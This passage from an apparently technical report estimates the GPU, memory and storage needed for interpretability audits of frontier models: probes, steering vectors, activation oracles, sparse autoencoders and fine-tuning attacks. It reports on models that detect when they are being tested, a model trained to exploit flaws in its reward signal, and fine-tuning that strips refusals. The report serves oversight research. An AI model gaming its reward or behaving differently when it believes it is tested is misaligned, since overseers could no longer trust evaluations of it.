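| 5 trillion | 4 bits | 2,500 GB | 3 | 884 GB |
| 5 trillion | 8 bits | 5,000 GB | 5 | 640 GB |
| 5 trillion | 16 bits | 10,000 GB | 10 | 1,280 GB |

Actual model files are somewhat larger than the 4-bit figures. Kimi K3's files are 160 GB larger, probably because the format stores scaling factors alongside the weights and some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

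### Splitting a model across GPUs

No single GPU can hold any of these models, so the software has to divide them. Engineers combine several methods.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices into pieces and puts one piece on each GPU. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, then the GPUs exchange and add up their parts before the next step. This exchange happens many times per token and needs very fast links, so engineers usually confine tensor parallelism to one node.

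Pipeline parallelism gives each node a run of consecutive layers. For a model with 93 layers on two nodes, the first node might hold layers 1 to 47 and pass its result to the second. In the standard design, this result is one residual-stream vector per token, about 14 KB at Kimi K3's width, so slower links between nodes are tolerable. (Kimi K3 itself passes more, because its later layers also read earlier residual streams.) The drawback is that the second node is idle until the first finishes, unless several requests are in progress at once.

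Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. With 16 GPUs, each GPU could hold 56 of the 896 routed experts in a layer, and the software would send each token to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it.

Splitting a model across GPUs affects how tools read and steer its activations. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU in a group has the same residual stream once their partial results have been summed. According to its documentation, *vLLM-lens*, the UK AI Security Institute's vLLM plug-in vLLM-Lens therefore records activations from only one GPU in each group, but has to apply a steering vector on all of them. Values inside a layer may be split across several GPUs, in which case a tool has to combine the pieces to read them.

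### Why one copy may not be enough

Several researchers can share a copy of the model for much of this work. vLLM processes tokens from many requests in the same batch, and vLLM-Lens tracks which tokens belong to which request, so one researcher's steering vector doesn't change the others' results.

Some work cannot share a running copy of the model. Researchers need a separate copy if they change the weights, or if they compare an earlier checkpoint or the 16-bit version with the 4-bit one. Gradient work usually needs one too, because it requires different software. New code also calls for a separate copy because it can crash a shared server or disturb other people's measurements. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that OrigaMI does not strictly separate the memory of tools running side by side and does not check custom code for safety.

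A team of any size probably needs at least two copies of the model, one shared for reading and steering and another for experiments that might break it. Two copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits take four nodes, or 32 GPUs. Four researchers who each need their own copy would use 64 GPUs.

### Training and running a probe

A probe needs labelled examples and very little computing power beyond the model's own. To detect lying, for instance, a researcher would work as follows:

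1. Collect texts in which a model lies and similar texts in which it tells the truth.
2. Run each text through the model and save the residual-stream vector h at several layers. In vLLM-Lens the request names the layers and asks for a single output token, since only the activations matter.
3. Pick which tokens to use, such as the last one, or average over the whole answer.
4. Fit the classifier p = σ(w·h + b). Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, b is a single number, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the lies and low for the truths.
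5. Choose the best layer using texts held back from training, then test the probe on texts of a different kind.
6. Run the probe on ordinary conversations and set an alarm threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

Kimi K3 has a width of 7,168, so a probe at one layer has 7,169 parameters, and an ordinary computer can train it. Running the probe adds 7,168 multiplications per token to a model that uses 104 billion parameters per token.

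Activations take little storage if the researcher saves them selectively. For 10,000 texts, saving one 16-bit vector per text takes 143 MB, and saving one per text from each of the 93 layers takes 13 GB. If each text has 1,000 tokens, saving the vector for every token at a single layer takes 143 GB, which approaches the bulk storage that sparse autoencoders require. Saving only the last token's vector also saves time. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the code page for a similar plug-in, reports that the delay from last-token capture does not grow with prompt length.

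Probes tend to fail at the fifth step. A probe can pick up the format of the texts, as mentioned earlier, or stop working when the inputs change. Blum and colleagues cite Google, which needed different misuse probes for Gemini when the inputs shifted. A facility therefore needs realistic test data on site, including ordinary user conversations if the developer will supply them.

### Building and applying a steering vector

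Steering works because the residual stream is a running total, so a vector added at one point is still in the input to later layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, singles out this property as the basis for much of the field's analysis.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the procedure Anthropic used to steer Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the belief that it was being tested. With the controls discussed earlier added as a final step, it runs:

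1. Write a prompt stating that the model is undergoing testing, and a matching prompt that does not.
2. Run both and save the activations at every layer.
3. Subtract one set from the other to get the steering vector v for each layer. With many pairs of prompts, use the average difference.
4. Run the evaluation again while adding the vector at every layer: h ← h + αv. Anthropic scaled v so that α = 1 matched the average size of an activation in the middle layer. A negative α steers away from the belief.
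5. Try several values of α and check that the model still writes sensibly. Anthropic found that values between −0.1 and 0.1 generally kept Opus 4.6 coherent.
6. Repeat everything with unrelated vectors of the same size.

Anthropic gradually changed the steering strength α from 0 to −0.1 across nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness of being tested even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced both the awareness the model stated and the awareness the researchers measured from its activations.

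A full set of steering vectors for Kimi K3 would take up little more than a megabyte. Steering experiments need a lot of compute because the whole evaluation is repeated for every vector at every strength. Testing one target vector and 20 control vectors at five strengths each takes 105 runs.

Steering can also be conditional. In an example that Blum and colleagues use, the software adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 only if the activation at layer 12 is similar enough to a stored vector.

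A probe's success at one location in a model does not show that steering will work there. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) measured toxic language at six kinds of location in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried to reduce it at each. The locations where toxicity was easiest to detect tended to be worse places to intervene (rank correlation −0.43). The outputs of feed-forward steps showed the least toxicity, yet changing those outputs reduced toxicity the most.

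The toxic signal was also less concentrated in the larger model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step) carried about 35% of it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the top five carried about 10%, and disabling the heads that the method flagged worked no better than disabling random ones. Researchers should expect to search for the right layer again on the proprietary model, and their schedule should include time for this.

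### Models that describe activations in words

Researchers use probes and steering vectors to test ideas they already have, and they can get new ideas from a model that turns activations into text. The two main designs for such a model have very different hardware needs.

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a varied mix of tasks, and their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, adapted with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It works in four steps:

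1. Run the text through the original model and save the activations of interest.
2. Write a question, such as "Does the model believe it is being tested?", with a placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. Switch on the LoRA matrices and run the question. When the model reaches a placeholder, the software adds a rescaled copy of the saved activation to the oracle's own activation at that position.
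4. Read the answer.

Because the added matrices are small, one running copy can serve as both the model under study and the oracle. vLLM-Lens supports this directly by applying the saved activation as a steering vector only at the placeholder. A facility that can run a model can therefore run an oracle for it, if someone has trained one.

Oracles are convenient but often wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from one oracle's developers that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". Asking several times and keeping only the answers that agree helps remove invented answers. Oracles can also miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that the concept is absent.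 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rephrasing questions slightly moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

The natural language autoencoder described earlier does not need a question, so it is useful when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it switched language. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

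Descriptions often get specific details wrong while staying close to the theme. For example, the description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king who isn't in the passage. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

The researchers also checked the method's measurements of evaluation awareness against ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Taking that 4% as a rough noise level, they found awareness rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. But they sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript, and on a blackmail test this missed awareness that the model had stated explicitly. The rates are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model believes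 it is being tested.

The autoencoder needs much more compute than an oracle. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is a full-size copy of the model under study. The reconstructor, which turns the descriptions back into activations, is another copy, cut off at the layer the activations come from. For Gemma 3 27B, the main phase of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Kimi K3 is about a hundred times larger. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard that as about the practical limit.

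The developer could spare visitors most of this expense by lending them a trained autoencoder. The facility would then need only enough memory to run the verbaliser, which for Kimi K3 means another two nodes at 4 bits. Anthropic's autoencoders seem to keep working on later fine-tuned versions of a model, although the researchers did not study this carefully.

### How fast the tools run

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published benchmarks for vLLM-Lens. The single-GPU test generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older open-weight model from Meta, while saving one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which saved nothing. It was much faster than the alternatives:

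| Software | Speed advantage of vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library | 8.1 times |
| NNsight 0.6.3, an interpretability library, running on vLLM | 10.6 times |
| TransformerLens, an interpretability library | 44.8 times |

The institute tested its own tool, vLLM-Lens, on the cluster where it had tuned the tool, and said this might bias the results. The gap with NNsight may already have closed on one GPU, where a development version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens, but that version was 1.9 times slower on four GPUs.

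Blum and colleagues found a similar gap in independent tests on an 8-billion-parameter model. Steering a single layer increased the average delay between output tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, but by only 1.2% with OrigaMI. The main cause is how the tools run the researcher's code. vLLM normally records the model's whole sequence of GPU operations and replays it without waiting for the CPU. The slower tools interrupt that sequence to run the code, while OrigaMI builds the code into the recording. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach in the current version of IBM's plug-in.

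Across nine tools and four models, OrigaMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 20% reduction for vLLM-Lens, because the two tests measured different work. The vLLM-Lens test copied a full activation vector for every token out of GPU memory, while most of OrigaMI's tools do their calculations on the GPU and return a few bytes at most. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the 20% slowdown if they know in advance which probe they want, but not if they need the raw activations.

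The institute also timed larger models on a cluster with four H100s per node. Every run used three lie-detection probes to score 371 examples from a role-playing dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Nodes | GPUs | Time (min:sec) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 0.90 |
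| GLM-5 (8 bits) | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 1.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 1.18 |

The institute ran Kimi K2.5 on the equivalent of two eight-GPU nodes. Sixteen standard H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and the model's weights would need 2,000 GB at 16 bits, so it must have used a lower-precision version, and the results describe that version. GLM-5 took longer to run than Kimi K2.5, although it is smaller and ran on more GPUs, which suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to running time.

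All these runs were short. Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, scoring 100,000 of them on Kimi K2.5 would take about 20 hours on the same 16 GPUs. The work is expensive because a facility has to buy enough GPUs to hold the model in memory, but those GPUs can then do a great deal of probing. Long agent transcripts and repeated steering runs would take more time, and encrypting GPU memory would slow everything somewhat.

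The benchmarks stop at 1 trillion parameters, and OrigaMI's largest test model had 123 billion. Neither set of results shows how well the tools would run on a model the size of Kimi K3.

### What these tools cannot yet do

vLLM-Lens reads and changes only the residual stream. To study individual attention heads or the router that picks experts, a researcher has to edit the plug-in's source code. The institute says coding agents manage this fairly easily, which is a help only if the facility allows them inside.

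Attention scores, which record how much each token draws on every earlier one, are especially hard to capture. Modern software computes them in small blocks and discards each block immediately, so it never stores the full table in the GPU's main memory. Ko and colleagues save the queries and keys, then use them to recompute the scores for selected heads. OrigaMI modifies the attention calculation to keep only scores above a threshold. Because a token's scores add up to one, at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the text is. In a test with 16,000-token prompts, OrigaMI's method reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores.

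A proprietary model may not run in vLLM, since its developer may use in-house software. Even for open models, Blum and colleagues had to place OrigaMI's access points by hand for each new architecture. For a secret architecture, the developer would have to have its engineers do this or let visitors see enough of the code to do it themselves. The access agreement should cover this work, as well as installing and maintaining the tools.

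Caching can also spoil an experiment without any visible error. To save time, serving software often reuses cached work when two requests begin with the same text. If one request is steered and the other is not, the cached values are wrong for one of them. OrigaMI does not yet support different tools on requests that share a cache, so researchers should turn cache sharing off when they compare steered and unsteered runs.

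### What gradients add

Saving activations, steering and running an oracle need only forward passes. Computing a gradient also needs a backward pass, which uses intermediate results that serving software discards. Pettyjohn and colleagues measured the extra memory for one fairly light method, the lens.

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a prediction of the next token, showing which answer is most likely at that point. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to the activation and needs no training. A trained lens adjusts the activation before applying that step. If the activation has d numbers, a full adjustment needs about d² parameters. OmniLens passes the adjustment through r numbers, where r is much smaller than d, so it needs only about 2dr parameters.

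Lenses were placed at 482 points in Llama 3.3 70B, where the activation dimension d is 8,192. Training takes 12 bytes per lens parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and eight for the optimizer's running averages.

- Full lenses have 32.35 billion parameters and need 388 GB.
- OmniLens with r = 64 has 0.51 billion parameters and needs 6.1 GB.

Training also compares each lens's prediction with the model's across the whole vocabulary, which takes roughly 7 bytes of memory per vocabulary entry for every token of text. For 2,048 tokens and Llama's vocabulary of 128,256, that is 1.84 GB. Using smaller batches or comparing only the most likely tokens reduces the memory needed. On GPT-2, a small model, comparing only the top 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB but nearly doubled the error in the early layers.

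Training a lens may not be worth the effort. The logit lens, which needs no training, did as well as OmniLens, a trained lens, on five tests of detecting prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in a model's input). Both were nearly perfect. OmniLens did better on harder knowledge questions, scoring 0.80 against the logit lens's 0.68 on one set, where chance is 0.5. A facility could reasonably start with the logit lens.

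The largest run trained lenses for Llama 3.1 405B on 96 GPUs with 40 GB each, or 3,840 GB in total. The model's weights took 812 GB, which would fit on a single H200 node for ordinary use. Training used up to 37.1 GB on each GPU, of which only about 8.5 GB was weights. The run lasted eight steps of about five and a half minutes each, enough to show that the method runs at this size but not that it produces good lenses. At that speed, the 250 steps that the researchers used for their 8-billion-parameter model would take 23 hours, or 2,200 GPU-hours. Fewer, larger GPUs would probably waste less memory on duplicated data.

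Training a lens takes relatively little memory, because the backward pass goes through the lens and the final prediction step but not through the model's layers. A gradient-based search for harmful prompts takes more, because its backward pass goes through every layer to the input. The usual way to save memory is to keep only the vectors that enter each layer and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass of computation. For a 10,000-token text and a model with Kimi K3's width and depth, the saved vectors take about 13 GB, and recomputing one layer at a time needs some additional memory.

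The weights are often the bigger problem. Software that runs 4-bit models quickly usually has no backward pass, so researchers may have to load the weights at 16 bits. A model the size of Kimi K3 would then need six nodes instead of two. Computing a gradient for every weight would take another 5,600 GB of memory.

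## Training sparse autoencoders and similar tools

A sparse autoencoder for one layer of a frontier model can have 14 billion parameters, compared with a few thousand for a probe on the same model, and it is trained on billions of activations. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, and researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. It produces a long list of candidate concepts, called features, which researchers can search for things they did not expect.

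### How the training works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on its open Gemma 2 models. Each autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector x and a dictionary of M features, where M is much larger than the number of entries in x:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

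Here f lists the strength of every feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero because σ removes any value below a threshold. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant. Training reduces the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Since no one knows the best balance in advance, Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions at each location, over 2,000 autoencoders in all.

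The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model over a large sample of text and collect x for every token at the chosen layer.
2. Shuffle the activations so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts.
3. Compute f, x̂ and L for each batch, and adjust the autoencoder's weights.
4. Put x̂ back into the model in place of x and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.
5. Label the features by examining the texts that activate them.

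Training a sparse autoencoder requires gradients for the autoencoder but not for the model, so fast 4-bit serving software can produce the activations. The autoencoder then learns features of the 4-bit model rather than the original.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the model computed them. A transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward step and learns to predict the step's output, y, using a sparse list of features. Its reconstruction error is ‖y − ŷ‖² instead of the autoencoder's ‖x − x̂‖².

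Transcoders let researchers follow a computation from one layer to the next. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give a simple formula for the influence of an earlier feature i on a later feature j:

influence = (strength of i on this token) × (d_i · e_j)

The vector d_i is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream, and e_j is the direction that feature j responds to. The formula covers direct influence and ignores changes in attention. Circuit tracing repeats this kind of calculation backwards from the model's answer to build a graph of the features that contributed to that answer.

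A crosscoder learns one shared list of features for activations from different layers or different models. Safety researchers can use one to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, since a feature that only the fine-tuned model uses may show what the training added.

Comparing a base model's features with those of its chat version can produce false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their first crosscoder used a common sparsity penalty, based on the sum of feature strengths, and flagged 3,176 features as unique to the chat model. About two-thirds of these were also present in the base model, but the penalty had pushed their smaller contributions to that model to zero, or the crosscoder had represented them with other features. A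 second crosscoder, which kept only the strongest features in each batch, flagged 134 features, only one of them incorrectly.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained cross-layer transcoders for *Gemma Scope 2*. In this design, which came from Anthropic, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler circuit graphs, but their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. The team trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, the team trained crosscoders that each covered four layers.

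The simpler graphs may also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, used a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder gave the right answers but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it is a reason not to make cross-layer transcoders a basic requirement for a facility.

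### A worked example

Suppose a model has 61 layers and Kimi K3's width of 7,168. At 16 bits per value, one activation vector takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes. One billion tokens therefore produce about 14 TB of activations per layer, or about 875 TB for all 61 layers.

A dictionary of one million features has an encoder and a decoder with 7.168 billion weights each, about 14 billion parameters in total. At 12 bytes per parameter, the figure used earlier for training lenses, training it takes 172 GB of GPU memory, more than one H200 has. Dictionaries of this size for all 61 layers would have 874 billion parameters in total, close to the size of a frontier model.

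Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and training one takes about six. Running the whole model therefore takes about 80 billion operations per token, and training a single million-feature autoencoder takes slightly more, about 86 billion.

The GPU-hours in the table are based on each GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. A large model spread over several nodes may run much more slowly, so the actual GPU-hours could be higher. The calculation uses 8 billion training tokens per dictionary, the same as for most dictionaries in Gemma Scope.

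| Plan | Parameters | Activations stored | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 131,000 features, reusing 320 million activations | 1.9 billion | 4.6 TB | 80 |
| One layer, 1 million features | 14 billion | 115 TB | 920 |
| All 61 layers, 1 million features each | 874 billion | 7,000 TB | 29,600 |

The first plan would take an afternoon on two nodes. The last would take 19 days on 64 GPUs, if nothing failed and every setting was right on the first try.

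Cross-layer transcoders need far more parameters than ordinary transcoders with the same number of features. With 16,384 features per layer, ordinary transcoders for all 61 layers would have 14 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder for each of the 1,891 pairs of writing and receiving layers, so it would have 229 billion. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, so their computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The parameters still have to fit in memory, and training the cross-layer transcoder in this example would take about 2.7 TB.

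### What published projects have used

Gemma Scope is the best-documented large project. It used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth of that is more than 40,000 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) put the figure at about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B. The project produced 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates, for models with at most 27 billion parameters. Google trained autoencoders for only three layers of the largest model.

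Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce it, roughly five times as much as for the first release.

Training a single tool for a small model takes little compute by comparison. Minder and colleagues estimate that repeating all the experiments in their paper would take about 180 H100-hours. Collecting the activations took 8 H100-hours per model, and training one crosscoder then took 10 hours on an A100, an older GPU. The same work on Llama 3.1 8B took two and a half to three times as much compute.

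It is harder to plan compute for natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps. Their main training phase for Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU-hours and produced an autoencoder for only one layer.

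### Storing activations or generating them again

Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations on disk. They calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than running the model over the text again. Storage also let them retrain an autoencoder to try a different λ.

The disks have to be fast as well as large, because a small autoencoder processes each batch so quickly that it can be left waiting for data. In the worked example, training a dictionary on 8 billion tokens in a day means reading 115 TB, or 1.3 GB per second. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 GiB per second to keep a small autoencoder supplied with data from Gemma 2 9B. They reduced the load by having several training jobs share one server, which read each batch from disk once and passed it to all of them.

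Lieberum and colleagues note that generating activations as needed makes more sense if disk space or speed is limited, or if researchers already know which settings they will use. An isolated facility could easily be short of disk space because it has to buy disks rather than rent extra space temporarily.

Generating activations again is also less wasteful when the dictionaries are large, because one pass through the model produces activations for every layer. In the plan for all 61 layers, training ten dictionaries at a time takes about 1.7 TB of GPU memory, which two H200 nodes can provide. Seven passes over the text would then cover every layer. At about 440 GPU-hours per pass, running the model would take 3,100 GPU-hours, compared with 29,000 for training the dictionaries, and the facility would avoid storing 7,000 TB. If researchers want to retrain one layer's dictionary many times,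 storing that layer's activations is the better choice.

### How many distinct activations training needs

A facility can also store a smaller set of activations and use each one many times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tested this by holding the total amount of training fixed and varying the number of distinct activations. As that number grew, quality rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The table shows results for 1.28 billion training tokens on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. "Enough" means that the share of the activations' variance the autoencoder explained was within half a percentage point of the best result for an autoencoder of its size.

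| Features | Distinct activations that were enough | Storage saved | Variance explained at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 times | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 times | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 times | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 times | 72.0% |

For the smallest dictionary, this reduced storage from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB.

A dictionary needs about 1,250 distinct activations per feature, so doubling its size doubles the requirement. If that ratio held up to a million features, a dictionary would need 1.25 billion distinct activations, or about 18 TB in the worked example. Reusing activations would then save nothing in a run of 1 billion tokens but would cut storage more than sixfold in a run of 8 billion. This extrapolates well beyond the evidence, because Koriagin and colleagues tested no dictionary above 128,000 features and no model above 8 billion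 parameters. They also ran each main configuration only once. The requirement varied with the type of text as well. With 32,000 features, mathematical text needed twice as many distinct activations as Python code.

Safety researchers have another reason to store more than the minimum, which is that a small set of activations may miss rare features. If a feature appears in a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are treated as independent, a set of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million, and training on the same set again doesn't add it. Researchers would be unlikely to notice the omission from the quality score, because missing one rare feature barely changes the average variance explained. But an auditor may be looking for rare behaviour, such as a response to a hidden trigger.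 Adding text likely to provoke that behaviour would probably help more than enlarging a general sample.

### Labelling the features

A trained dictionary is a list of unnamed directions, or features. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. They then test the label by having a language model predict, from the description alone, which new texts will activate the feature. An isolated facility therefore needs a capable language model on site, which could be an open-weight model or the proprietary model itself.

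Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured compute time and storage on one A100, using transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer. Running 24 million tokens through the model and saving the active features in every layer took 5 GPU-hours and about 12 GB per layer. That is about 500 bytes per token per layer, because the software stores only the few features that are active. Analysing the inputs that activate 1,000 features then took 8 GPU-hours. Studying each feature's effect on the next 15 tokens would take an estimated 12 more GPU-hours.

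At 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, analysing a million-feature dictionary for one layer would take 8,000 GPU-hours, nearly nine times as many as training it took in the worked example. A frontier model would probably need more, since the analysis runs the model both forwards and backwards. Researchers should therefore label features as they come up in an investigation. They can use the saved feature activations to do this without another pass over the whole text sample.

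### Are the tools worth the cost?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, especially in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The main reply is that this task favours probes. The researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it, so they had little use for a tool for finding concepts without labels. McDougall and colleagues, who work on the same team, released Gemma Scope 2 later that year and pointed to a surge of research that uses such tools to study how models behave. They say they are more interested in tracing large circuits and debugging strange behaviour than in new autoencoder designs. Their list of open problems still includes whether autoencoders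 can beat simple baselines on practical tasks.

There is some good evidence that these tools can find features that affect what a model does. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder found separate features for different kinds of refusal in the chat model. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese. Strengthening a feature associated with stereotypes made it raise a different objection to the same question.

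Results are weaker in audits, which are a harder test. In AuditBench, features helped an AI investigator with some hidden behaviours but not on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a model from an earlier study that had been trained to exploit known flaws in its reward signal, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the agent's success rate with any combination of other tools. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the reward in general. Natural language autoencoders did help, even when the agent could not search the training data.

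The choice of training text may explain much of this failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on general text. An earlier study of the same kind of model found that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the text that had created the flaw, and failed without that text. Needing that text is a serious limitation, because an auditor who had it could simply search it.

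The standard quality scores may also have made these tools look better than they are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a few enormous values can make most of the variation in a layer's activations fall along a single direction. An autoencoder then scores very well if it reconstructs that direction, even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance, the error on the rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight Chinese model, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

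The same problem affects which features seem important. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders repeatedly from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions did not reappear in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who studied only the top-ranked features in these models would mostly be studying features that depend on the random starting point.

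Delisle and Tan's fix, which takes little compute, was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top features then reappeared in the affected models, but roughly a third to a half of all features still changed from run to run. Their autoencoders were small and trained on little text, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported figure.

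A probe is a better tool than a sparse autoencoder for a known concept. Sparse autoencoders are most useful for exploratory work, though the one direct comparison in an audit favoured natural language autoencoders, which cost much more at frontier scale. A sparse autoencoder for a single layer is still reasonable for a facility that wants to do exploratory work, but one for every layer is hard to justify on the present evidence.

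### Training on site or borrowing from the developer

A facility should ask the developer for trained tools before anyone trains new ones. The developer may already have them, and it has the original training text and far more computing power. One set can also serve many visiting projects, which saves each team from repeating the training. The tools can come from a slightly different version of the model. McDougall and colleagues adapted autoencoders for the base Gemma models to the chat versions with further training, which was quicker than starting from scratch.

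The request should include:

- the layers covered, and the version and precision of the model that produced the activations;
- a description of the training text, so that researchers know which concepts the tool may have missed;
- reconstruction scores with the dominant direction left out, and the loss in the model's own accuracy when the reconstruction replaces the real activations;
- a second dictionary trained from a different random start, for at least one layer;
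- existing labels, with the texts that support them.

It is risky for auditors to rely entirely on dictionaries from the developer whose model they are auditing. A dictionary can lack a feature because the training text left out the relevant material, and an auditor can't tell this from the dictionary alone. The facility should therefore be able to train an autoencoder for one layer on text the auditors choose, and a crosscoder to compare two versions of the model.

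In the worked example, two nodes beyond those running the model and about 120 TB of fast storage would be enough for this. The storage would hold 8 billion activations from one layer, or smaller reusable sets from about 25 layers. Teams that want to take a trained dictionary out of the facility would also need the developer's agreement and approval from export review.

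## Fine-tuning attacks and tests for hidden abilities

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to examine a model without changing its weights. In a fine-tuning attack, they train the model further and then test it again to see whether it has lost its safeguards or shows new abilities. These attacks can test three claims a developer might make.

| Claim | Further training | Evidence against the claim |
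|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Examples of answering them | It answers, and is still competent |
| The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | Text on that subject or a related one | It scores like a model that never lost the knowledge |
| The model cannot do some dangerous task | Practice at the task, usually by reinforcement learning | It does the task |

A successful attack disproves the claim. A failed one shows only that this attack, with this budget, did not work. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of resistance. An attack protocol fixes which parameters the attacker trains, the optimiser, the step size and how the attacker samples data. If L(θₜ) is the model's loss on the attacker's data after t steps, its resistance is

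τ = the smallest t for which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε

A different protocol, or a different target ε, gives a different τ for the same model.

### Do refusals survive?

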